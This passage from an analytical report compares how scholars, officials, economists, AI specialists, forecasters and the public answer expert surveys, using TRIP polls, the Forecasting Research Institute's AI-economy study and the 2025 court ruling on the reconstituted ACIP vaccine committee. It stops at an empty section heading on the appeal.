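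The surveys were not identical. The scholars were told to put their political views aside and use their expert knowledge, while the report on the officials' survey mentions no such instruction. The polls were also at least seven months apart, which can affect the answers. In March 2022, 53 percent of scholars put Sweden's chance of joining NATO, the Western military alliance, within five years above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10. The following winter, 90 percent of officials did. Sweden had applied to join in May, between the two polls, so the officials could give a higher estimate without any special insight.

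The delay may explain some differences in preferences as well. These are the shares who scored their support for each country's membership above the midpoint:

| Country | Scholars | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 79% | 93% |
| Ukraine | 35% | 44% |
| Georgia | 27% | 33% |
| Moldova | 33% | 28% |

Officials were no keener than scholars on admitting Moldova, which suggests that they were not simply keener on expanding the alliance. The largest gaps are for Sweden and Ukraine, the two countries that applied to join between the polls. The scale again made a difference. Of these officials, who used a scale from 0 to 10, 13 percent gave Ukraine the maximum score, compared with 27 percent of officials who used a scale from 0 to 100.

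Readers of published polls may not learn which profession was polled. Taiwan News reported the scholars' poll as the view of "foreign policy experts". Later in 2022, a project at CSIS, a Washington think tank, polled 64 "leading experts" on Taiwan, 51 of whom were former government officials or analysts. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs pools several professions in its surveys of opinion leaders. In 2014 and 2016, so few business, labour and religious leaders replied that it had to weight them heavily. For example, if 20 union leaders reply and are weighted to count as 100, each one's opinion counts five times.

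### Why officials and scholars might differ

Officials have read intelligence reports and met foreign diplomats, but secret information seems unlikely to explain the Taiwan results. If it did, one would expect the groups to differ most in their forecasts, which were nearly the same. They disagreed most about refugees, where intelligence is of little help. The secret information officials had also goes out of date after they retire.

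Officials may also have a better idea of what is feasible. Someone who has enforced trade restrictions might well doubt that American companies could suddenly stop buying Chinese electronics. That would fit the officials' lower support for a boycott, but not their higher support for a no-fly zone, which would be harder to enforce and could mean shooting down Chinese aircraft.

Careers are another possible explanation. A former official who hopes to serve the next president has a reason not to sound weak on China. *Under Pressure*, a 2023 survey of 495 foreign policy professionals, mostly from think tanks, found that about 22 percent said they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones. Such pressure should matter less in a survey that publishes no names than on television. But institutional loyalty can shape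 what people sincerely believe. More than a third of the officials who gave their length of service had worked in government for at least 30 years, and they may have come to trust the tools their departments use.

Officials may also have thought differently before they took the job. The best evidence on this concerns think tanks. In *What Do Think Tanks Think?*, Hanania and Abrahms (2022) compared think-tank staff with professors of international relations on a standard measure of support for military force. The staff were 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen staff member would be more hawkish than a randomly chosen professor about 63 percent of the time. The gap shrank but remained significant when the researchers controlled for political ideology. They think the main reason is that people who favour intervention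 look for jobs with influence, perhaps because they know that powerful institutions prefer to hire hawks. But a single survey cannot easily distinguish this from the effect of working at a think tank.

Scholars and officials differ in their politics. In the Taiwan surveys, 66 percent of scholars were Democrats and 4 percent were Republicans, compared with 44 and 22 percent of officials. That is not enough to explain the gap over refugees. The share of Republicans differs by 18 points between the groups, and support for taking in refugees differs by 19. If profession made no difference and only Republicans answered differently from everyone else, Republicans would have to be more than 100 points less favourable, which is impossible. Even if independents answered exactly as Republicans did, both would have to be about 72 points less favourable than the rest.

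Ideology might explain more than party does. About 41 percent of the officials called themselves conservative on economic issues, nearly twice the share who were Republicans. TRIP (2020) reports that only 11 percent of scholars in a 2017 poll called themselves conservative on economic or social issues.

TRIP's researchers could learn more from the answers they already have. Of the officials who described their careers outside government, 38 percent had also held a position at a university. If experience in office changes people's minds, long-serving officials should differ from newer ones with the same politics and age, but if selection explains the gap, the two groups should give similar answers. As with academics, following the same people over time would be better.

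### Political elites and the public

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) addresses the question of selection by comparing political elites, such as legislators and officials, with ordinary citizens. Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both. In a typical experiment, half the respondents might read about a threatened ally that is a democracy and half about one that is not. The difference between the two groups' answers is the treatment effect. Kertzer subtracted the effect among citizens from the effect among elites.

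Only 19 of the 162 comparisons, or 11.7 percent, showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Elites and citizens also held similar attitudes to foreign policy once Kertzer controlled for demographics. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the experimental result held up in many robustness tests. Bram reports a similar result from five newer experiments, in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

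Some of the other 143 comparisons may have missed real differences. Suppose an experiment splits 100 officials and 1,000 citizens each into two equal groups and asks a yes-or-no question on which opinion is roughly even. If the true treatment effects for officials and citizens differed by 20 percentage points, the experiment would miss the difference about half the time, even without the correction. Officials and citizens can also react similarly but start from very different opinions. For example, a scenario could make both 10 points more willing to use force even though officials were 30 points more willing to begin with.

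The economist Tyler Cowen overgeneralizes in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) when he concludes from Kertzer's abstract that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group rather than from expertise. In early March 2022, 74 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported a no-fly zone over Ukraine. A week later, only 7 percent of the scholars surveyed by Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues did. The public answered yes or no while the scholars ticked items on a list, but that difference can hardly account for the 67-point gap.

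The scholars' effect estimates suggest a better explanation, which is that many members of the public may not have realised that enforcing a no-fly zone could mean fighting Russia. The scholars rated how likely Russia was to use conventional weapons against NATO countries in the next month. Without a no-fly zone, 5 percent gave a score above the midpoint, compared with 61 percent if NATO imposed one. Kertzer's findings are a good reason to suspect selection when elites and the public want different things, but they do not show that expertise never matters.

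Kertzer compared other groups, but his work suggests a way to compare officials with professors. Researchers could match the two groups on age, sex, education and politics before attributing any remaining difference to experience. Even then, education is awkward to hold constant, because graduate training is part of what makes someone an expert.

### Development officials and researchers with the same evidence

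Scholars and officials may disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence differently. Eva Vivalt, Aidan Coville and Sampada KC examined the second possibility at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance projects in poorer countries. According to Social Science Space's *Talk* (2024), they presented evidence to policymakers, practitioners and researchers, studied how each group weighed it, and found that participants gave good news more weight than bad.

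For example, an official might expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 5 percentage points, then read two equally good studies, one finding 9 points and the other 1. If she gives her original view and both studies equal weight, she will still expect 5. If she counts the encouraging study twice, she will expect 6. A panel of people who weighed evidence this way would overestimate what programmes achieve even if everyone had read all the research. If researchers lean the same way as officials, adding them to the panel will not correct the error.

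Slides from the World Bank describe a related experiment by the same three researchers, with 156 policy professionals at five workshops. It examined how policymakers value advice from local experts compared with formal evidence from impact evaluations, which are studies that measure what a programme caused. The policymakers were government officials, some with the power to make decisions and others in technical roles such as monitoring. The practitioners were mostly operational staff of the banks, along with some people from non-governmental organisations. (Both count as practitioners in the broader sense used for expert panels.)

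An official can understand the evidence and still prefer local advice, because an evaluation in one country measures what a programme did with that country's teachers, roads and budgets. A local adviser may know that half the schools in the next district have no teacher for the programme. But the adviser may also want the programme for other reasons, and the official cannot easily tell.

### When to include practitioners

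Practitioners have the strongest claim to expertise on questions about implementation. Someone who has run a sanctions office is likely to know how long it takes to identify a company's owners, which allies will cooperate and where staff will run short. Scholars often have to reconstruct such things years later from documents and interviews. A panel of professors might correctly estimate what a policy would achieve if the government carried it out as written, but be wrong about what would happen in practice.

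The case against counting officials as experts is strongest when the question is whether their own work succeeded or deserves more money. An official who spent three years negotiating an agreement will find it hard to say that it achieved nothing. RAND's gun survey had a similar problem with policy advocates, as do surveys about the economic effects of AI with people who work in the industry. Scholars also have stakes, such as a theory they have defended for twenty years, but they seldom judge a policy they ran themselves.

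Scholars also have an advantage on questions about rare events, because even a long career in government includes few wars or nuclear crises, while a researcher can compare dozens. Practitioners may vividly remember the events they lived through and give them too much weight.

Neither scholars nor officials have a special claim to be right about policy preferences, so a survey should ask about a policy's effects separately. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*, which surveyed scholars in the first week of March 2026, just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. About 86 percent of the scholars opposed the American decision. The researchers then told them to put their politics aside, and 81 percent said the attack would make the United States less secure. They were more divided on other effects. 56 percent thought the attack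 would make nuclear proliferation more likely, while 23 percent thought it would make a democratic Iran more likely and 32 percent thought it would make one less likely. A model trained only on the 86 percent figure would not capture these disagreements.

The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll found even less support among specialists. Just before the attack, 5 percent of 641 scholars of the Middle East favoured war with Iran. The university presented this as a disconnect between experts and policymakers, but the poll did not survey officials. A president can go to war against the advice of most of the people who work for him, so the decision does not show how their opinions were distributed.

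Former officials are a possible compromise, because they know how government works and no longer have a department to protect. They are also easier to recruit, since serving officials may need permission to answer. But they may still defend decisions they made in office, and some hope to return. Their knowledge of procedures and personalities also goes out of date, so a survey should record when each of them left.

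## The economic effects of AI as seen by economists, AI specialists, forecasters and the public

The scholars and officials in the TRIP surveys answered at different times, which made their answers harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, mostly avoided this problem by giving four groups the same questionnaire about AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups made similar forecasts but wanted noticeably different policies.

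### How the researchers drew each group

To qualify as economists, participants needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. The researchers looked for people who had published on AI, growth or technological change, or who had spoken at events about AI and the economy. They also invited winners of the Nobel Prize in economics and all past and present members of the Clark Center's American panel, but only two of these people are in the final sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the 69 participants "leading economists". That description is generous, since only 37 percent of them had published in one of the discipline's top five journals.

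Of the 52 "AI experts", 27 were research or engineering staff at companies that develop or apply the most advanced AI models, and 25 worked on AI policy at American think tanks and similar organisations. Neither group had to know any economics.

The 38 superforecasters had either finished in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency or predicted very accurately on a public forecasting website. The tournament and the website dealt mainly with geopolitics, so the superforecasters' records are only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast the economy of 2050. The institute recruited them through its own contacts. The 401 members of the public came from an online platform for survey participants.

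The survey took eight hours on average, and the institute paid experts $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts it contacted (3 percent) finished, and the researchers then removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. About 1.4 percent of the invited staff at AI companies finished, compared with 38 of the 54 superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues corrected for non-response only among the economists. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those on the invitation list, so Karger and colleagues reweighted them by experience and continent. North Americans were 35 percent of the participants. If they had made up 60 percent of the list (an invented figure), each of their answers would count 1.7 times (0.60 / 0.35), and everyone else's 0.6 times (0.40 / 0.65). The adjustment made the growth forecasts slightly more cautious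 and the employment forecasts more extreme.

Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure. An economist who spends a working day answering questions about AI may well find the subject more important than a colleague of the same age and continent who declines. The other groups were too small to reweight, and Karger and colleagues say their results describe only the people who took part.

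### Similar forecasts

The researchers described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not businesses had adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student can. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn.

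| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (average probability) | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Annual economic growth, 2025–29 (median) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
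| Labour participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

Labour participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025, and an ageing population would probably reduce it even without AI. Economists expected it to be 59.2 percent in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI, which would mean about 11 million fewer people in the labour force.

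The groups differ most in their forecasts of economic growth in the 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. The AI experts' forecasts also vary widely, with the middle half running from 3.1 to 10 percent, compared with 3 to 4.5 percent for the economists. Replacing economists with AI experts on a panel would therefore change the spread of opinion as well as its centre.

The AI experts forecast higher growth than the economists did, but also worse outcomes for workers and households. If progress is rapid, they expected 8 percent unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6 percent, and a lower income for the typical household. They also expected workers to receive 40 percent of economic output, compared with the economists' 45 percent. People who work on AI might have reasons to exaggerate its benefits, which could explain their higher growth forecasts but not these less favorable ones.

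The questionnaire may have produced some of the agreement. All respondents saw historical data beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to past trends. The researchers also asked people with inconsistent forecasts to revise them, and dropped some who did not. The growth figures for 2025–29 come from 66 of the 69 economists but only 295 of the 401 members of the public, so the public's median probably reflects its more careful forecasters.

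Another survey shows how much two samples of the same profession can differ. In February 2026, researchers gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to a standing panel on AI. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. That difference is slightly larger than the largest gap between the four groups' medians in the main study. The panel selected its economists differently, but they also answered later than many of the main study's respondents, and opinions about AI may have changed by then. The two samples' economic forecasts differed much less.

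### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

An economist who expects little extra growth from AI may think AI will improve slowly, or that even very capable AI will take decades to change how businesses work. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI's progress rather than about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread.

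Respondents had given a low, a middle and a high forecast for several outcomes, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers used these to estimate a full probability distribution for each person and then combined the distributions. The combined spread has four sources, shown here for the economists:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
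| Disagreement between economists about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement between economists makes up only 16.4 percent of the spread in their growth forecasts, because each economist was very unsure of their own predictions. Almost all of that disagreement is about what the economy would do within a given scenario, contrary to Cunningham's view. The AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern.

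The figure for disagreement about scenarios is so small partly because of how the method calculates it. In effect, it is

Var(p) × (m_rapid − m_other)²

where p is the probability that each economist gives to rapid progress, m_rapid is the group's average forecast if progress is rapid, and m_other is its average forecast otherwise. If the two averages are close, even a large disagreement about the probability contributes little. The median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2025–29 after rapid progress and 2.6 percent after moderate progress, so the choice of scenario made little difference to the forecast. Karger and colleagues also give an invented example with two forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 percent after rapid progress and 2 and 2.4 percent otherwise. There, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the spread. A panel of people who expected explosive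 growth from rapid AI could therefore produce a very different result.

The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress. Two economists who differ only on that probability could therefore appear to disagree about the economy. The effect seems small for growth in 2025–29, because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests that combining the scenarios accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 points.

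A more serious problem affects the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the next 20 years. Economists who agree about 2030 may still disagree about AI in 2045, and the method would count that as disagreement about the economy. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6 percent of the spread in economists' participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7 percent for 2050, and this problem could be one reason for the increase. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that respondents may have imagined different AI abilities when reading the same scenario. Their conclusion is therefore better supported for 2030 than for 2050.

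### Six policies

The researchers also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies, and separately what each would do to growth and labour participation. They counted anyone who would adopt a policy with only minor changes as a supporter.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support for displaced workers | 71.8% | 19.9% | 78.5% |
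| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |

The retraining policy would give workers up to $25,000 a year for two years. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that 69.2 percent of the AI experts and 76.3 percent of the superforecasters supported it, which works out to 36 of 52 experts and 29 of 38 superforecasters. Universal basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month, and the job guarantee would offer a federally funded job paying at least $15 an hour to anyone who wanted one. Majorities of economists also favoured more generous unemployment insurance (62.3 percent) and a large federal programme to speed up AI research (55.8 percent). The sixth policy was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, which 45.9 percent of economists opposed.

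Pooling the 69 economists and 401 members of the public puts support for the job guarantee at 51 percent. Giving the two groups equal weight reduces this to 35 percent. Equal weighting would hardly change the forecast for labour participation in 2050, because the two groups' medians are less than two points apart. The choice of respondents therefore matters much more for the policy preferences than for most of the forecasts.

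The economists' preferences do not follow from their forecasts either. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour participation more than any other policy, but supported it least. They expected better unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but most supported it anyway, some as a source of social stability. They must have considered other effects or values, such as how useful the guaranteed jobs would be or whether providing them would be worth the cost.

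The policies also included taxes. Basic income, for example, required a 15 percent tax on all goods and services, so some of the 38.2 percent of economists who opposed it may have objected to the tax more than to the payments.

### Economists and the public on other questions

Similar gaps exist outside AI. In 2013, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the views of a panel of economists with those of the American public on a range of policy issues. The Economics Observatory, a British website about economic research, reports that the share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap was widest on the topics where the economists agreed most with one another.

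Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because economists who agree with one another will usually be far from a divided public, whatever the subject. If 60 percent of the public agrees with a statement, the gap is 10 points when economists split evenly, 40 points when they all agree with it, and 60 points when they all disagree.

The Economics Observatory describes a newer comparison, which found an average gap of 25 points. The researchers asked 100 members of the public about ten statements that the Clark Center's 41 American panelists had answered. The smaller figure does not show that the gap has narrowed, because the statements were different and so few people took part.

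The published shares also leave out everyone without a definite opinion. Among those who took a side, 7 percent of economists and 80 percent of the public thought that a law against price gouging (charging excessive prices during a shock such as a shortage) would serve the economy well. But 60 percent of the public took no side. Putting these people back changes the picture:

| Statement | Group | Agree | Disagree | No definite opinion |
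|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law against price gouging would serve the economy well | Economists | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| | Public | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Corporate market power is a significant factor in inflation | Economists | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| | Public | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| AI will substantially raise income growth | Economists | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| | Public | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| Secure semiconductor supplies should be a key national aim | Economists | 76% | 0% | 24% |
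| | Public | 39% | 2% | 59% |

(The last column includes panelists who did not reply.)

Most economists rejected a price-gouging law, while most of the public had no firm view on it. On semiconductors, almost everyone who took a side agreed, so economists can have a strong consensus without disagreeing with the public.

Responses to the statement about AI also show how much the form of a question matters. Economists were twice as likely as the public to agree that AI would substantially raise income growth. But when Karger and colleagues asked for numbers, the public's median forecast of economic growth in the 2040s was half a percentage point higher than the economists'. The surveys polled different economists at different times, but anyone relying on only one of them could be wrong about which group is more optimistic.

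### Knowledge, interests and trust

The most obvious explanation is that economists know more. A shopper may see only that a law against price gouging keeps prices down, while an economist also expects it to discourage sellers from bringing in more supplies. If so, better-informed members of the public should be closer to the economists. The Economics Observatory reports that the roughly one third of the public sample who rated their knowledge of economics at seven or more out of ten were no closer, with the same average distance of 25 points. But that is only about 33 people, who may have overestimated their knowledge. They were also more willing to give opinions, which may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

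In the AI survey, the public saw the same historical data as the economists and made similar forecasts, but still wanted different policies. They expected labour participation to hold up slightly better than the economists did, so greater fear of job losses can hardly explain why they were four times as likely to support a job guarantee. They may still have misunderstood what the guarantee would do, which requires different knowledge from forecasting AI's economic effects.

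Values and material interests could explain much of the remaining difference. An economics professor is unlikely to need a federal job at $15 an hour, and may care more about the programme's cost than a worker with an insecure job does. AI experts have interests too, since the research programme would send public money to their field and the electricity tax would fall on companies like theirs. Researchers could test the role of income by comparing economists with equally well-paid people who have never studied economics, such as dentists. Income would be a better explanation than economic knowledge if the dentists supported the guarantee as rarely as the economists did, and a worse one if they answered like the rest of the public.

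A third possible explanation is distrust in how a government would carry out a policy, though the available comparisons give this little support. Someone may accept that a tax with a rebate would leave most households better off, but doubt that the rebate would arrive. One Economics Observatory statement proposed a special tax on large oil companies, with the money going back to households. Among those who took a side, 77 percent of the public and 54 percent of economists thought it would be an efficient way to protect the average household. If the public had expected the government to keep the money, it should have been less enthusiastic than the economists. The public also liked a job guarantee more than economists did, although it would require the government to run an enormous programme.

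Distrust of companies fits the answers on price gouging and inflation better than distrust of government does. Distrust of government could still matter where economists favour a scheme that the public rejects. Researchers could test this by showing all respondents the same policy and telling half of them to assume that officials will carry it out exactly as promised. If the gap between economists and the public is smaller in that half, distrust of government explains part of it.

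Values and interests, together with different beliefs about what the programme would achieve, seem the most plausible explanation for the two groups' disagreement over the job guarantee. To separate the effect of beliefs from that of values and interests, researchers would need to ask both groups what they think the programme would cost, how useful the work would be and how the programme would affect private employers.

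### Estimating what an informed public would think

Researchers can also try to estimate how the public would answer if everyone were well informed. They first measure respondents' knowledge, usually with a short quiz. Then they estimate how opinions differ between more and less informed people of the same age, income, education and so on. Finally, they predict how each kind of person would answer with a high level of knowledge, and average the predictions according to each group's share of the public:

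p_informed(answer) = Σ_g w_g × p_g(answer, given high knowledge)

Here is an invented example for a price cap, in which half the public has a low income and half a high one:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well informed | 20% | 60% |
| Support among the well informed | 60% | 40% |
| Support among the rest | 80% | 60% |

Actual support is 76 percent in the low-income group and 48 percent in the high-income group, or 62 percent overall. Among well-informed people, support is 60 percent in the low-income group and 40 percent in the high-income group, so the estimate for an informed public is the average, 50 percent. Polling only the well-informed would give 45 percent, because three quarters of them have high incomes. The adjustment keeps poorer people's views from being underweighted because fewer of them are well informed.

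The method's weak point is its assumption that uninformed people would, if they learned more, think like similar people who are already informed. People choose what to learn, just as academics choose their fields, and someone who takes an economics course may have opposed price caps beforehand. Age and income will not capture this difference, so the method may count a difference in outlook as an effect of knowledge.

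An experiment avoids this problem by giving information to a random half of the respondents. But a page of facts teaches much less than an education does. If opinions do not change, the page may have been too short or unconvincing, so the result would not prove that knowledge is irrelevant.

### When to leave the public out

A gap between experts and the public is a good reason to exclude lay respondents from an expert panel when the question is about effects, the answer depends on technical evidence, and there is some sign that differences in knowledge cause the gap. The question of whether limits on price gouging cause shortages probably meets these conditions. Most of the public had no definite view of the proposed law, and adding the few who did to a panel of economists would make the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is.

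Disagreement with economists is not enough reason to exclude a group. If organisers removed every group that disagreed, readers could learn little about the evidence from the agreement that remained. Lay respondents also know some things that economists have to estimate. For example, economists expected basic income to reduce labour participation because some people would stop working. People who might receive $1,000 a month can say whether they would give up their jobs, although they may predict wrongly.

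The case for excluding non-experts is weakest for policy preferences, because these depend partly on values. On the job guarantee, the public's 57.1 percent and the economists' 13.7 percent are both worth reporting under separate labels.

By the early 2030s, researchers will be able to compare each group's predictions for 2030 in the AI survey with what happened, which will be a better test of forecasting expertise than credentials. If members of the public prove as accurate as the economists, it will be hard to justify leaving the public out of the next forecasting panel. The results could also help researchers weight respondents by their forecasting records.

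## Vaccine and climate committees and the legal test of a balanced panel

The organisers of the surveys described so far could invite whomever they liked, but a federal law restricts how American government departments choose their advisory committees. In 2025, two departments assembled panels, one on vaccines and one on climate change, whose members often disagreed with prevailing scientific opinion. Medical and environmental groups sued over both, so judges had to consider what makes a panel of experts balanced.

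### The balance rule

The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs committees that give expert recommendations to the executive branch. Congress passed it because such committees were multiplying and often worked out of public view. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in "the points of view represented and the functions to be performed". Agencies must also prevent the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the committee.

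The act does not specify which points of view a committee must balance. A committee on flu vaccines could be balanced between paediatricians and geriatricians, between people who want more vaccination and people who want less, or between doctors and insurers. The act also sets no ratio, so nobody can tell from its text whether a view held by one scientist in twenty should get one seat in twenty, half the seats or none.

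Judges also tend to defer to agencies on scientific matters. In a 2020 case about a directive that barred a class of scientists from advisory committees, the federal appeals court in Boston accepted that an agency could strike many balances, but held that courts can still ask whether a committee's balance is fair, given its functions. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the main ruling in the vaccine case, Murphy (2026) adds, drawing on an earlier decision, that Congress wrote the act to limit officials' discretion and so probably did not mean to leave the balance rule to those officials.

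The rule also has two purposes that can conflict. When Murphy considered whether the medical groups had a right to sue, he relied on earlier decisions that treat the rule as guaranteeing some representation for people directly affected by a committee's work. When he examined the committee's members, he asked what they knew about vaccines. A parent with no medical training might provide that representation but not the expertise. Collins and Evans made much the same distinction between owning sheep and knowing about them.

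### The replacement of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised on the use of vaccines since 1964. Its members vote on recommendations in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, decides whether to adopt them. Most private insurers must then cover the recommended vaccines at no cost to patients, and several public health programmes also follow the committee's recommendations.

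On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, and he announced the first replacements two days later. Selection had traditionally taken about two years. Staff would email a call for candidates to 30 partner organisations, past members and academic centres, and a steering committee would review applicants' CVs, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. Murphy estimates that Kennedy's first round took less than four months, even if it began when he took office in February.

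Kennedy justified the dismissals by citing the members' financial ties to drug companies, according to tdefender in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The newsletter belongs to Children's Health Defense, which is trying to join the lawsuit. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the lawyer Aaron Siri instead complains that the old members cared almost exclusively about promoting vaccines and paid little or no attention to their safety.

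Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern under the act and a reason to examine members one by one, but Kennedy dismissed everyone at once. Even if some of the old members had conflicts, that would not show that their replacements know enough about vaccines.

### Recommendations before and after

The clearest comparison is on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. Under the old committee, the CDC recommended a routine dose at birth. In December 2025, the new committee voted 8 to 3 to leave the decision to individual parents.

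In September 2025, the new members had also voted to move the COVID-19 vaccine from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making". When a vaccine is routine, a doctor should give it unless there is a medical reason not to. Under shared decision-making, the doctor and patient (or parent) decide together, with no default. The CDC had previously put only four vaccines in this category, each for specific age groups with certain risks.

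Murphy's ruling gives no vote counts for the old committee, so it can be used to compare the committees' recommendations but not their distributions of opinion. Even the 8 to 3 vote does not show whether the eight doubted the vaccine's safety, thought the risk of infection was too small to matter, or simply wanted parents to choose. The first two are estimates of effects, and the third is a policy preference.

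The vaccination schedule is an even less reliable guide to the committee's opinion. In May 2025, while the old members were still in place, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, and the CDC weakened or removed those recommendations without consulting the committee. In January 2026, the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, and the committee had no part in most of the changes. A researcher who treated the schedule as a record of the committee's views would attribute to members positions they had never voted for.

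### Six of fifteen

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups challenged both the new committee and the changes to the schedule. On March 16, 2026, Murphy found that they were likely to win on the main points. He wrote that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the committee's 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. His assessments of individual members show how he reached that number:

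| Murphy's assessment | Members |
|---|---|
| No evidence of relevant vaccine expertise | 6 |
| Some arguably relevant experience, but not enough to be an expert | 3 |
| Challenged by the plaintiffs, but not found to lack expertise | 4 |
| Appointed in February 2026 and assumed to be qualified | 2 |

The six members with meaningful experience are in the last two rows and include two whose qualifications Murphy did not examine. Only four of the 13 he did examine passed.

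The first row includes a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon with more than 120 publications. Murphy did not question their standing in their own fields. The three members in the second row are harder to classify. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT, had written two papers on vaccines, both posted online in 2025. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s. Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist, had spent more than two decades studying tuberculosis and other infectious diseases. A threshold that counted all three as experts would raise the total from six to nine, and vaccine experts would go from a minority of the committee to a majority.

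Murphy also had little evidence. The government relied on short biographies from the committee's website and did not explain how the members' experience related to vaccines. Siri, who supports the new committee, calls this defence pathetic and says government lawyers could have filed members' full CVs. The finding is therefore a preliminary judgement about what the government had shown, and a fuller record might change the count.

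### How the court linked expertise to balance

Murphy asked whose points of view were relevant to the committee's function of advising on vaccines. The committee's charter required expertise in areas such as immunisation practice, vaccine research or the assessment of vaccine safety. He concluded that a "committee of non-experts" could not represent a fair balance of views within the relevant scientific community, because its members did not belong to that community.

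Under this reasoning, Murphy did not need to count supporters and critics of vaccines. The plaintiffs had argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views, but he did not base his decision on that claim. By his approach, 15 vaccine researchers with differing views could be a balanced committee, but seven enthusiasts and eight sceptics with no relevant training could not.

Murphy also relied on the committee's membership balance plan, which likewise describes balance mostly in terms of background. Under the plan, the committee should have a mix of specialties and perspectives, including paediatrics, nursing, consumer issues and state health departments. Kennedy's department had neither followed the plan's appointment procedures nor explained why not. Murphy treated this as further evidence that the committee was unbalanced, and as a separate reason to find the appointments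 unlawful.

The step from the law to the six-of-fifteen finding has a weakness. The regulation that applies the act says that technical committees "should include" people with relevant qualifications, and a committee with six such people meets that wording. The argument that every member must have expertise rests mainly on the charter, whose wording the department can change.

Murphy issued a stay, which temporarily suspends a government action, though news reports often call it an injunction. He suspended the 13 challenged appointments, every vote those members had taken and the January changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. The plaintiffs had asked him to forbid the committee from meeting, and the government wanted him to suspend only as many appointments as needed to restore balance. He rejected the government's proposal because he would in effect have been choosing the members himself,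 and because he thought the whole appointment process was tainted.

### The appeal and the new charter

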